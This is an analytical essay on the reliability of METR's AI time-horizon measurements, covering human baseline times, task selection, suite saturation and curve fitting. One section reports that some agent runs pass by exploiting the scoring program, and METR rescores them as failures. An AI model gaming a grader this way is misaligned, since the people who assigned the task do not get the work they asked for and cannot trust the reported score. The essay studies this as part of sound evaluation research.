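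Witkin's advice to learn nothing from the graph is therefore too pessimistic about the long-run trend. His case is stronger for the recent trend, because an 18-fold error confined to tasks longer than an hour would be enough to explain the whole rise from one hour to 12, although an error that uneven seems unlikely. Moss (2026) finds in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that several models fit the past equally well but give very different forecasts, yet still thinks METR's own model "gets the main story right".

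An error that grows with models' release dates could also produce a straight line, and this possibility is harder to dismiss. AI companies train heavily on problems that a program can check, and they have targeted the kinds of cybersecurity and machine-learning tasks that fill much of METR's suite. If this training doubled models' horizons every 14 months without making them better at anything else, it would account for half of a seven-month doubling rate. Keeping METR's tasks private stops models from memorizing them but not from practicing on similar ones. Kwa concedes that to avoid overestimating real-world performance, METR would have to build checkable tasks that are more realistic than the ones companies train on.

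METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports similar trends on benchmarks outside software, but these don't settle the question. Witkin argues that companies train for those benchmarks too, and that many of the benchmarks' human completion times are guesses. He is right that the results aren't independent. Still, a model that passes more and more private tasks it has never seen has become better at that kind of task, however it was trained. It is unclear how much of the improvement carries over to other work, which is a problem for the later claims in the chain.

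In November 2026, METR tested this more directly with tasks that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) likewise finds much shorter horizons in company data on real work. But poor judgment doesn't rule out a large effect on AI research. Earlier in November, METR had concluded in a heavily redacted study that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic.

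## Are the human completion times accurate?

Witkin suspects that METR's human times are too long, which would make its horizons too long as well. But METR describes some errors that make its times too long and others that make them too short.

### Who did the timing

METR hired contractors and timed them on the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. According to Kwa and colleagues, most of them had attended one of the world's top 100 universities, and those who did software tasks had more experience than those who did machine learning or cybersecurity tasks. Witkin objects that METR found many of them through its staff's contacts. A group recruited that way is probably better than average, and Kwa and colleagues agree that the contractors are likely much more skilled than the typical software engineer. That makes the recorded times too short for an ordinary engineer, though they may be too long for a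 top one.

METR paid baseliners for up to eight hours on a task. Hourly pay gives people a reason to work slowly, as Witkin says, but the bonuses give them a reason to hurry. Kwa and colleagues note that someone stuck on a hard task could often expect to earn more by guessing quickly, or by giving up and moving on to a different task.

In TH1, people failed about half of their attempts at the longer tasks (they succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench). On the SWAA questions, METR's employees succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts. The HCAST and RE-Bench tasks that anyone completed had between three and four successful attempts each, on average. For TH1.1, Fithian puts the typical number of attempts at about four per task, including failures.

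METR includes only successful times in the geometric mean. If three people finish a task in 40, 60 and 150 minutes, METR records about 71 minutes. If a fourth person gives up after six hours, the recorded time is still about 71 minutes.

On RE-Bench, METR gives people a fixed amount of time and measures how well they score. These people could use AI tools, so the scores that agents have to match may be too high, which would make horizons slightly too short.

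### What happens to failed attempts

Kwa and colleagues left out the failures for two reasons. METR would have needed many more attempts to work out how people's chance of success on each task rises with time. The researchers also thought many people had failed for reasons that don't apply to AI agents, such as lacking the right expertise or getting bored. Failures were so common that the baseliners' own 50% horizon would be only about an hour and a half.

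Leaving out unfinished attempts makes long tasks look shorter. abstractapplic (2025) points out in *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* that METR effectively stopped most attempts at eight hours. Suppose five people would need 4, 6, 8, 12 and 16 hours to finish a task. With an eight-hour limit, only the three fastest finish, and METR records the geometric mean of their times, 5.8 hours. With no limit, it would record 8.2 hours.

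Quick guesses also make the estimated human times too short, because a lucky guess is averaged in as an unusually fast success. Both problems are worst on long tasks, where often fewer than half of the baseliners succeed. They therefore shorten the measured horizons of strong agents more than those of weak agents, which makes progress look slower than it is, the opposite of what Witkin suspects.

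In his January note for METR, Kwa mentions survival analysis as an alternative. Medical researchers use it when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. Applied to METR's data, if someone gave up on a task after six hours, it would treat that as evidence that the task takes that person more than six hours. This would raise the recorded times, possibly too far, since a person who quit out of boredom might have been ten minutes from finishing.

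### What changes when the times are uncertain

In the reanalysis of 29 November 2026, ErnestScribbler allowed for three sources of uncertainty in the human times: failed attempts, the small number of successful ones, and METR's rough estimates for tasks nobody had completed under timed conditions. He or she carried this uncertainty through to the models' horizons and the doubling time. AI wrote nearly all the code, which is public.

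Counting the failed attempts raised horizons by 28 to 47%. A one-hour horizon would become 77 to 88 minutes. With horizons doubling every seven months, that increase equals two and a half to four months of progress.

Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Counting the failures hardly affects the slope, because it raises all the horizons by fairly similar amounts. If the weakest model's horizon rose by 28% and the strongest model's by 47%, the difference would add only 0.2 doublings to the nearly 12 that METR measured between 2019 and 2025.

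The confidence intervals widened by 14%, which seems surprisingly little when most tasks have so few timings. ErnestScribbler's results imply that people's times on the same task typically differ from the average by a factor of about 2.3. With n successful attempts, the typical error in the recorded time is then a factor of

2.3^(1/√n)

A time based on three attempts could easily be off by a factor of about 1.6 in either direction, so a task that METR records as taking an hour could take the typical baseliner 37 minutes or 97. Across the suite's many tasks, overestimates and underestimates tend to cancel. They cancel less well among the longest tasks, because a task is more likely to end up in that group if its recorded time is too high. This is why METR's correction for noise mattered much more for Claude Opus 4.6 than for earlier models.

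Errors in the human completion times don't cancel out if they all go in the same direction. When ErnestScribbler tried a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people, horizons changed by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon on TH1.1, which is 5 hours 20 minutes, could then be anywhere from 2 hours 19 minutes to 12 hours 16 minutes. METR's published interval covers almost the same range but doesn't account for this error.

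An error of that size is quite plausible for some comparisons. If 2.3 is one standard deviation, it is roughly the gap between a typical baseliner and one faster than five out of six. Engineers at the leading AI companies could well be that much faster than METR's typical contractor. An agent's horizon measured against those engineers is therefore likely to be much shorter than the published one.

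### Did better people do the harder tasks?

ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger baseliners had worked on the harder tasks, but says that such a bias could change the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues may have introduced it by trying to match people with suitable tasks. It could also have arisen because METR averages only the times of people who succeed. Nearly everyone succeeds on an easy task, so the average includes slow people as well as fast ones, but on a hard task the weaker people fail and their times are left out.

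Either way, the times for hard tasks would be too short relative to those for easy tasks. Suppose the people who timed the longest tasks were 2.3 times as fast as those who timed the shortest, and that speed rose steadily with task length. If people of equal skill had timed every task, the suite would span about 14.5 doublings of human time instead of 13.3, and the doubling time would be about 190 days instead of the measured 207.

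The bias could also run the other way if the times for the long tasks are too long, as Witkin suspects. Real progress would then be slower than it appears on the chart. METR's machine-learning and cybersecurity baseliners had less experience than its software engineers, and Kwa and colleagues concede that skills varied significantly and that the matching was unlikely to be perfect. A person working outside their specialty may lose only a minute on a simple task but several hours on a complicated one.

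The tests that Kwa and colleagues ran on the fastest and slowest times don't show whether the fastest person on a hard task is a better or worse engineer than the fastest person on an easy one. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to find out.

### Newcomers against maintainers

METR's baseliners also start every task without knowing the project. The HCAST tasks need little background, but people still have to orient themselves. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that baseliners spent more than a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to set up port forwarding (a way of routing network traffic). On tasks of five to 15 minutes, they spent between 25% and 75% of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

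HCAST times include these minutes, but on the SWAA questions the clock starts after the person has read the general instructions and stops when they choose an answer. If half of a ten-minute HCAST task is overhead, counting it adds one doubling between the SWAA questions and that task. This would make progress from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 look faster than it was. After GPT-4, the overhead makes progress look slower, because it is a smaller share of longer tasks.

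The lack of background matters more in real codebases. To see how much, Kwa and colleagues recorded how long the maintainers of one of METR's code repositories took to fix five recent issues, and asked outside contractors to fix the same issues. The maintainers graded the contractors' fixes as they would grade a colleague's. A fix scored 1 if they could accept it as it was, 0.75 if it had only small flaws, and 0.25 if it needed changes first.

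Only four pieces of work have times for both groups. The last column is the difference between the two times.

| Work | Maintainer | Contractor | Contractor's score | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix an error caused by a missing file or folder | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 1 | 76 minutes |
| Correct the weighting in a statistical calculation | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 0.25 | 93 minutes |
| One half of an issue that METR split in two | 5 minutes | 69 minutes (slightly different version) | 1 | 64 minutes |
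| Write simple comments in ten files | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 0.75 | 88 minutes |

Contractors took about 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. The smallest ratio comes from the statistical fix, where the contractor's work wasn't good enough to accept, so the true ratio there is probably higher.

The extra time varies much less than the ratio. It is between 64 and 93 minutes on all four, and averages about 80. Contractors seem to need a fixed amount of time to learn the repository, rather than being slower in general. If the extra time is fixed, a job that takes a maintainer eight hours would take a contractor about nine hours and 20 minutes, which is only 17% longer.

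If the extra time contractors need is fixed, that would undercut one of Witkin's main arguments. The gap between contractors and maintainers makes progress look too fast only if it grows in proportion as tasks get longer, and in these four cases it doesn't. But all four took a maintainer 20 minutes or less. Longer tasks may need more background knowledge, and Kwa and colleagues note that junior engineers often take weeks to start contributing at a new company. Four results are too few to show that the extra time stays fixed, but they are also poor support for applying an 18-fold correction to tasks that take days.

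Kwa and colleagues also gave the issues to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. The agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would. Writing the comments took a maintainer under five minutes, but no agent succeeded in about 30 runs. These results support METR's advice to compare agents with a freelancer or new hire. For a manager who wants to give small fixes to an agent instead of the person who knows the code, the published horizon could be ten or more times too long.

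### Tasks that nobody timed

All these problems concern tasks that METR timed. Fithian reports that METR had no valid timing for 29% of the tasks in TH1.1 (about 66 of 228), for example because too few people succeeded. For those tasks, METR uses an expert's estimate instead.

Long tasks are more likely to lack timed human runs. METR has none for 26 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and none for about 40 of the 197 shorter tasks, or about one in five.

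METR had some evidence for its estimates. For TH1, Kwa and colleagues used the length of quality-assurance runs, in which a person works through a task to check it but doesn't follow strict timing rules. They also looked at similar tasks that people had completed under timed conditions. At least one person had completed each task in the suite.

Both methods could easily give times that are too short. METR's own staff did many of the test runs, and they may have known more about the tasks than an outsider would. The times for similar tasks leave out failed attempts, so estimates based on them have the same bias. On the other hand, some tasks count as long only because somebody guessed too high. The estimates alone don't show which effect is larger. The size of the error can also vary with task length, as it did in the annotators' estimates for SWE-bench Verified.

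Missing human timings hardly mattered for older models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon is about an hour, so it depends mainly on tasks around that length, most of which people have timed. Opus 4.6's horizon of about 12 hours depends on the tasks with the fewest timings. However many runs METR gives an agent, its horizon can't be more accurate than the human completion times for tasks of about that length.

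### How METR timed the longer tasks in TH2

TH2 added even longer tasks, and METR seems to have timed people on very few of them. A METR contributor has said that only three had formal baselines, for which METR paid $200 to $350 an hour. Kinniment and colleagues cover "Difficulty Estimation and Baselining" in an appendix to their November update.

If the contributor's count is right, METR must have estimated nearly all of the very long times. It would also have only three similar timed tasks to compare a task with, so this kind of comparison, which METR used for TH1, would be much less useful.

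Cost is an obvious reason for having so few. At $200 to $350 an hour, an attempt at a 27-hour task costs $5,400 to $9,450. An attempt at a task of 167 hours, a working month, would cost $33,400 to $58,450, and the person might still fail. Cost also kept the original suite small. In a 2025 reply to abstractapplic, Kwa wrote that creating good tasks from scratch is very expensive and that the team had already spent more than $150,000.

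The horizon of up to 27 hours for the best public models probably means that they succeed about half the time on tasks that experts think would take a person 27 hours. If the experts' estimates were off by a factor of 2.3, the typical difference between baseliners, the true figure could be as low as 12 hours or as high as 62. Even 12 hours would be far beyond the one-hour horizon of early 2025. But a growth rate calculated from TH2 depends heavily on whether experts judge a 30-hour task as accurately as a three-hour one.

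### The data that would settle it

METR could answer some of these questions by releasing fuller records of the attempts it has already paid for. The most useful records would give each attempt's length and outcome, an anonymous code for the baseliner, and the reason for stopping. In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss also treats the human times as known because not all the raw data was available, and warns that this makes the intervals too narrow.

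With those codes, an analyst could separate how long a task is from how fast the people who tried it were. A simple version of the model is

log tᵢⱼ = dᵢ + sⱼ + eᵢⱼ

where tᵢⱼ is the time that person j took on task i. The term dᵢ stands for the length of the task, sⱼ for how slow the person generally is, and eᵢⱼ for everything else. If the people with low values of s did most of the long tasks, the analyst could correct for it. This only works if enough people attempted both short and long tasks. If one group did all the short tasks and another did all the long ones, the data can't show whether the second group was faster or its tasks were easier.

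Knowing why people stopped would help analysts handle failed attempts better. They could count an attempt that ran into the eight-hour limit as evidence that the task takes longer, and leave out one where the person was called away.

METR can't check its estimates for untimed tasks against existing records. It would have to pick some of those tasks at random and pay people to finish them, without telling them the estimate or stopping them at eight hours. Ten tasks might be enough to detect the threefold overestimate that could explain most of the recent acceleration. If the estimates and the new timings are each typically off by a factor of 2.3, ten comparisons would measure the average bias to within about a factor of two.

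If the ten tasks took 16 hours each on average, the successful attempts would cost between $32,000 and $56,000 at TH2's rates. Failed attempts might double that. This is a lot for one set of measurements, but less than METR had spent by 2025, and the measurements would test the part of the chart that matters most for forecasts.

METR could also repeat its comparison of how long maintainers and newcomers take on the same job, using jobs that take a maintainer a day or more. If newcomers still need only about 80 extra minutes, the human times for long tasks are close to those of an experienced employee. If they need five or ten times as long, a 27-hour horizon would correspond to only three to five hours of that employee's work.

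## How far do the results depend on the chosen tasks?

The choice of tasks adds more uncertainty to METR's time horizons than anything in the statistical analysis, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). The 228 tasks in TH1.1 belong to about 80 families and take people from one second to more than 20 hours, so only a few families fall at any one length. If the four-hour tasks happen to be mostly about computer security, a model that is weak at security gets a short horizon, even if it is good at other four-hour tasks.

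METR's confidence intervals account for chance in which tasks were chosen, because the resampling drops some task families and repeats others. But resampling can't add kinds of tasks that METR never collected.

### How tasks get into the suite

METR looks for tasks that meet certain conditions rather than drawing them at random from a list of the jobs that programmers and researchers do. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR concedes that it updated its task pool without "rigid selection criteria".

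METR's tasks have to be self-contained, so neither the agent nor the human baseliner knows the project beforehand. This keeps the comparison fair, but it also excludes the work in which an experienced employee has the biggest advantage. Horizons are therefore probably longer on these tasks than they would be on a programmer's whole job.

This effect probably grows with task length. Many one-hour jobs need no help from anyone, but Kwa points out in his January note for METR that most jobs lasting months require collaboration. No task in METR's suite involves going back and forth with a person, so its long tasks represent real work less well than its short ones. As models progress to longer tasks, their horizons could grow faster on the suite than on ordinary work. Kwa says it isn't even clear what a three-year horizon would mean. It could describe an AI that completes a three-year project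 with regular feedback from a manager, or one that needs no feedback, and METR's data can't show which.

Tasks also need a result that a program can score. AI companies can use the same kind of task for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens whatever led to a high score. Models therefore get the most practice on the kind of work that METR can include. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports that progress clearly sped up on several measures of AI ability, seemingly from 2024, when companies began releasing models trained to reason at length before answering. But it warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check.

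There is some evidence that easy checking matters even among software tasks. Agents do better on MirrorCode, another software benchmark, than on TH1.1. METR has suggested that this is because MirrorCode's tasks come with a precise specification that a program can check, or because companies already train on similar tasks. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* tests whether measurable properties of tasks explain where agents are unusually strong. It found little or no support for any of its hypotheses, though its author mostly blames the dataset and the method. So training on similar tasks is a plausible cause of the long horizons METR reports, but nobody has yet measured how much it contributes.

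METR's preference for tasks of a particular difficulty is a less obvious source of bias. Kwa writes that, like most people who build benchmarks, METR's researchers mostly make tasks that models can't do yet but might manage in one or two years. This keeps the tasks useful for comparing models, but it can make progress look faster than it is.

Suppose METR writes 100 one-hour tasks. Today's best agent solves 50 of them, and next year's agent solves the same 50 and another 25. The success rate rises from 50% to 75%. With a typical slope of 0.6, that means the horizon has grown by 1.8 doublings. Suppose instead that METR had thrown out half of the tasks that today's agent can solve, because they seemed too easy. Today's agent would solve 25 of the remaining 75 tasks, and next year's would solve 50. The success rate would rise from 33% to 67%, which means 2.3 doublings. Measured progress would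 be about a quarter faster, even though the two agents are the same.

In this example, the distortion is largest for models released around the time METR chooses the tasks. The effect could last longer if METR guesses what models will soon be able to do, because it will then favor areas where people already expect progress. In its 2025 comparison of different kinds of work, METR raised the same worry about benchmarks in general. It also expected benchmark tasks to be easier for AI than real work in the same field, but didn't know whether the gap was constant or growing. A constant gap would make every horizon too long but wouldn't change the doubling time.

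### The same models on two suites

When METR replaced its TH1 task suite with TH1.1, it ran some of the same models on both. This gives a rare chance to see how much the results change with the tasks.

| Model | TH1 horizon | TH1.1 horizon | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
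| Claude Opus 4 | 86 minutes | 101 minutes | +18% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

On the new suite, TH1.1, the oldest models' horizons fell and the newer ones' rose, which makes the trend steeper. If the suite had simply been easier or harder, all the horizons would have moved in the same direction. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 34 times as long as that of the November 2023 GPT-4 on TH1 and 89 times as long on TH1.1. The two models came out about two years apart, so the horizon doubled about five times in that period on TH1 and about six and a half times on TH1.1.

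Progress from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 looks faster on the new suite mainly because GPT-4's horizon falls from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. That fall accounts for 1.2 of the 1.4 extra doublings, and the rise in Opus 4.5's horizon accounts for the rest.

For all models since 2023, the estimated doubling time drops from 165 days to 131, so horizons grow 6.9-fold in a year instead of 4.6-fold. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, so the two trends use slightly different sets of models as well as different tasks.

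METR also changed the software that runs the agents, moving from its own system, Vivaria, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. It ran three models on both suites in Vivaria, so the software change can't explain the differences between those results. GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes on the old tasks to six on the new ones, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's stayed at 56, and o3's rose from 94 to 116. The ratio of o3's horizon to GPT-4o's therefore rose from 10 to 19, which adds almost one doubling between two models released 11 months apart. Some of that increase could be chance variation between runs.

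METR concluded that switching to the Inspect evaluation software explains a relatively small share of the changes in time horizons. That seems right overall, but it may not be true of every model, since moving to Inspect without changing the tasks cut GPT-4o's horizon from 9.2 minutes to 6.

METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and it considers the new suite an improvement. The trend became steeper with the new suite, as it would if METR had chosen tasks just beyond the ability of current models. But the 73 added tasks were HCAST tasks that were not in the original paper and passed METR's quality checks later, so the update isn't a clean test of how choosing tasks that way affects the trend.

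The new doubling time since 2023 falls inside the old confidence interval of 129 to 211 days, but METR itself points out that this is only limited reassurance. The interval describes how the result might vary with an entirely new set of tasks, whereas 155 of TH1.1's 228 tasks come from TH1, some in revised form. Replacing about a third of the suite shortened the doubling time by a fifth, so an entirely new suite could easily change it by more.

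### Fourteen tasks that decided the 2025 results

The December 2025 post *How to game the METR plot* found that only 14 TH1 tasks are between one and four hours long, the range where most of that year's frontier progress occurred.

The post uses Claude 3.7 Sonnet as an example. The model solved nearly 60% of the tasks between one and two hours long, yet METR gave it a horizon of just under an hour because it solved nothing between two and four hours, which pulled the fitted curve down. That range had only six tasks, most of them from capture-the-flag contests, in which the test taker breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. The post speculates that Anthropic was being careful about teaching its models to hack, in which case METR's figure partly reflected the company's safety policy.

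Fourteen tasks cover two doublings of task length, or seven tasks per doubling. As a rough approximation, each extra task a model solves in this range lengthens its horizon by about 10%, and seven extra tasks double it. At the long-run rate, a doubling takes about seven months.

A developer who wanted to lengthen its model's time horizon could work out what to train it on. METR keeps most of the tasks private, but the HCAST paper describes the topic of each one, so the developer could generate similar problems or buy them from a company that makes training data. Most of the tasks in this range involve cybersecurity or machine-learning engineering, and according to the post, OpenAI has said it targets those skills in its Codex coding models. The post doesn't accuse anyone of training for METR's chart. Companies have good commercial reasons to improve these skills, and doing so has the same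 effect on the chart whatever the motive.

Some replies defended METR. One commenter pointed out that METR had published an interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, so nobody should have read much into the exact figure. The post had also suggested that a new model would be almost guaranteed to stay on the trend if it solved one more task. Another reply said that this depends on when the model solves it, since a gain that arrives a year late falls below the trend line.

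These are good replies to the idea that the whole trend is an artefact, but they don't establish which of two companies has the more capable model. If the models' horizons differ by 30%, three tasks could account for the gap.

A few tasks had just as large an effect on TH1.1. Without the public tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon falls from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, and METR traced almost all of the drop to RE-Bench. Opus 4.6 succeeded in about 97% of runs on four RE-Bench tasks, up from an average of 25% for Opus 4.5.

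Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the suite's public tasks, though the result looks suspicious because anyone can read them. Opus 4.6 also does particularly well at other jobs that involve making code run faster or score higher, which suggests that its skill is real. METR suspects that the result shows how much a handful of tasks can matter. If so, a real improvement in one narrow skill added almost five hours to the time horizon, which people take as a measure of general ability.

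### Runs that exploit the scoring program

METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual inspection to find runs that passed by exploiting the scoring program. Several reviewers then check each suspicious run and decide whether to change its score.

METR describes this procedure on its page of current horizons but doesn't give the figures from before the rescoring. As a rough estimate, if an agent exploited the scoring in every run on three of the 14 tasks between one and four hours long, counting those runs as successes would lengthen its horizon by about a third. The effect would be larger at lengths where METR has fewer tasks.

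METR counts a run as a failure if the agent exploits the scoring program instead of doing the task. This understates the agent's ability if it could have done the task properly. The choice makes sense for a measure of useful work, because someone who gave the agent the same job at work would not get what they asked for. But it means that a horizon depends on how an agent behaves as well as on what it can do. If newer models exploit scoring programs more often than older ones, counting these runs as failures also affects the doubling time.

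### When the suite runs out of hard tasks

Even with its additional long tasks, TH1.1 was nearly saturated within about a month of its release, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Claude Opus 4.6, which METR added to its chart in February, has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. These figures include METR's correction of 3 March, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

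No task in METR's suite is longer than 30 hours, so the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.6, 66 hours, is more than twice the length of the longest task. METR got that figure by extending the fitted curve past the end of the data.

Saturation also makes the horizon sensitive to very short tasks, which should be irrelevant. METR's curve predicts almost certain success on these tasks, so even a few failures flatten it. For a model near the top of the suite, a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. Opus 4.6 occasionally fails trivial tasks, and when METR changed the data so that the model passed everything shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine.

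METR tried about ten other ways of fitting a curve to success against task length. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35%. The estimates generally changed less for models whose horizons are further below the longest tasks in the suite, because these models have both successes and failures around their horizon to constrain the curve.

In April, the journalist Timothy B. Lee warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that the most famous chart in AI might soon be obsolete. On 8 May, METR published a result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that TH1.1 figures above 16 hours are unreliable. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is below that limit, but more than half of its interval is above it, even on a logarithmic scale. As Cotra wrote in March, it is very hard to tell different levels of ability apart in this range.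 A reader can be fairly sure that Opus 4.6 is better than models with one-hour horizons, but not that a model with a measured horizon of 20 hours is better than one with 14.

Adding longer tasks, as METR did in TH2, solves this only for a while. If horizons double every four months, a suite with tasks four times as long lasts eight months longer. METR then has to find, test and time another set, and each set costs more than the last.

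### Other suites and other kinds of work

*WeirdML Time Horizons* shows how much a model's horizon can change when someone else chooses the tasks. On the WeirdML benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of about 38 hours, three times METR's figure. GPT-5 has a horizon of 14.5 hours, compared with METR's figure of about 3.5 hours, and a 2023 version of GPT-4 has one of 24 minutes, compared with about four. Some of the gap may come from WeirdML's figures for how long the tasks take humans, which a language model estimated. Even so, horizons grew at similar rates on both sets of tasks, doubling every 4.8 months on WeirdML and every 131 days (about 4.3 months) on METR's tasks since 2023.

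Both consist of technical tasks, though. In July 2025, METR extended the comparison to other kinds of work, using nine existing benchmarks for which it could estimate human completion times and find published scores for many models.

The data were rougher than in METR's own suite. Kwa timed himself on questions from one maths benchmark. For another, based on a 15-question school contest, he estimated how test takers should divide their three hours among the questions. For some benchmarks, only a total score was available, which isn't enough to fit both the horizon and the slope, so METR assumed its usual slope of about 0.6 and found the horizon that would produce the score. When METR tested this shortcut on its own suite, the results were usually within 25% of those from the full method and always within a factor of two.

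In maths, science questions and programming, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, with doubling times between two and six months. METR's tasks were in the middle of this group, so its choice of software tasks didn't produce an unusual result.

But when models had to operate a computer through its screen or web pages, their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than on programming tasks. A model with a 100-minute horizon on programming tasks would have had a horizon of one to two and a half minutes on this work. Trouble using the mouse may have been part of the reason. OSWorld, the paper that introduced one of the two benchmarks, found that inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75% of the failures it examined. That might not explain the poor results on the other benchmark, WebArena, where agents can read the structure of a web page as text.

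Time horizons on computer-use tasks were growing about as fast as those on programming tasks, and METR described them as about two years behind. If horizons double every four months, a two-year delay is six doublings, or a factor of 64, which is consistent with the gap METR measured. If the growth rates stay equal, models should be able to complete computer-use tasks of the same length as the programming tasks models could complete two years earlier.

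Other growth rates differed a lot. Horizons on the school maths contest doubled about every three months, while the horizon of Tesla's self-driving software doubled about every 20 months. The Tesla figure comes from a separate method, based on how long the software drives between failures. Over two years, the first rate multiplies a horizon by 256 and the second by 2.3. METR left video questions out of the main comparison because the length of a video barely predicts whether a model will answer correctly.

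These levels are now out of date. The best models had horizons of about 100 minutes on METR's own tasks at the time, compared with up to 27 hours on TH2 in November 2026. But horizons still differed greatly between kinds of work in early 2026. In his January note, Kwa estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. The same model had a horizon of about two hours on TH1.

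METR found no field in which progress was clearly slower than exponential, which suggests that rapid growth isn't limited to its own task suite. But all the evidence except the driving data came from benchmarks, mostly in fields where AI was already fairly good. The two most common highly paid occupations in the United States are management and nursing, and the benchmarks hardly test the main skills of either. METR also had little evidence about fields with short horizons, so it couldn't say whether AI would catch up or stall in them. This matters for forecasts of automation, because AI can't do a whole job until it has learned the last skill the job requires, and METR's chart mostly tracks skills that AI learned early.

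## Does human time measure how hard a task is for AI?

METR's success curve describes each task by one number, its human time. METR assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI, and that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty, so going from three minutes to six adds as much as going from five hours to ten.

If the first assumption fails, a horizon means little, because an agent that can do half of one-hour tasks may do about as well on ten-hour tasks. If only the second fails, horizons still rank agents in the right order, but equal distances on METR's chart can represent very different amounts of progress.

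### Replacing the straight line with a curve

Drew Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at UC Berkeley, tested the second assumption in October 2026, using METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. METR's formula makes the log-odds of success fall in a straight line as the logarithm of human time rises. They let the line bend:

logit(pⱼ(t)) = αⱼ − β f(log₂ t)

Here αⱼ is the ability of agent j, β is a slope that all the agents share, and f converts human time into difficulty for AI. If f is a straight line, this is METR's formula with one slope for everybody. Nguyen and Fithian made f a spline, a smooth curve joined together from several pieces, and required only that it never fall as tasks get longer. Because all 26 agents share the same f, their results combine to determine its shape. (METR had tried a separate spline for each agent, which didn't predict better than straight lines.)

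Their second model uses item-response theory to give each task a difficulty of its own:

θᵢ = f(log₂ tᵢ) + (effect of the task's family) + (effect of the task itself)

The log-odds that agent j solves task i are then roughly αⱼ − βθᵢ. Two 20-minute tasks can now differ in difficulty, and the difference is estimated from which agents solved each task.

In both models, f is nearly flat between two and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. In METR's suite, a 30-minute task is only slightly harder for AI than a three-minute one, while a five-hour task is much harder than a 30-minute one. An agent whose horizon goes from three minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon goes from 30 minutes to five hours, although both horizons grew tenfold.

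The flat stretch may partly come from the time METR's baseliners spent on instructions and submission, which makes a short task longer but no harder for an agent. Nguyen and Fithian take the human times as given, so they can't distinguish this effect from a real feature of AI.

The stretch covers 3.9 of the suite's 13.3 doublings, and the best agents' horizons passed through most of it in 2023 and 2024. Horizons above an hour are on the part of the curve where METR's assumption roughly holds.

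### Does the curve predict better?

A more flexible curve can nearly always fit the data it was built from more closely, so Nguyen and Fithian tested their models on data left out of the fitting. They split the 79 task families into five groups, fitted the models on four, and predicted the results on the fifth, repeating this until they had predicted every group. They kept each family within one group so that a model couldn't benefit from near-copies of the tasks it had to predict.

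They scored the predictions in four ways. One was the Brier score, the squared gap between the predicted chance of success and the result, where lower is better. A prediction of 70% scores 0.09 if the agent succeeds and 0.49 if it fails. Another was a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. The other two scored the 50% and 80% horizons directly. Both of their models beat the straight line on all four scores under each of three ways of weighting the task families, for a total of 12 comparisons.

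The 12 comparisons use the same runs, so they are much weaker evidence than 12 independent results would be. Most of the improvement came from agents with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For some of these agents, the new 50% horizon falls outside METR's 95% interval. For the strongest agents, the curved and straight versions are almost the same, so the correction barely changes recent horizons.

### Runs that agree too often

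METR's basic formula assumes that runs are independent and that the probability of success depends only on the agent and the human time. If an agent has a 70% chance of success on tasks of a certain length, six runs on one of them should all succeed or all fail only about 12% of the time (0.7⁶ + 0.3⁶). Agreement should be more common on very easy and very hard tasks. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that, over the whole dataset, an agent's runs on a task should be unanimous in about 60% of cases, but they are unanimous in 83%.

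Other agents therefore resemble GPT-5, which either always succeeded or always failed on most tasks that take humans around two hours. Human time only partly predicts which tasks an agent can do, and repeated runs of a task add less information than the coin-toss model implies. This doesn't undermine METR's confidence intervals much, because METR resamples whole tasks and task families as well as runs.

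### Predictiveness and comparability

Nguyen and Fithian distinguish two properties that a scale based on human time needs. Predictiveness means a task's human time predicts well whether agents will succeed. Comparability means the same ratio of human times represents the same step in difficulty everywhere on the scale.

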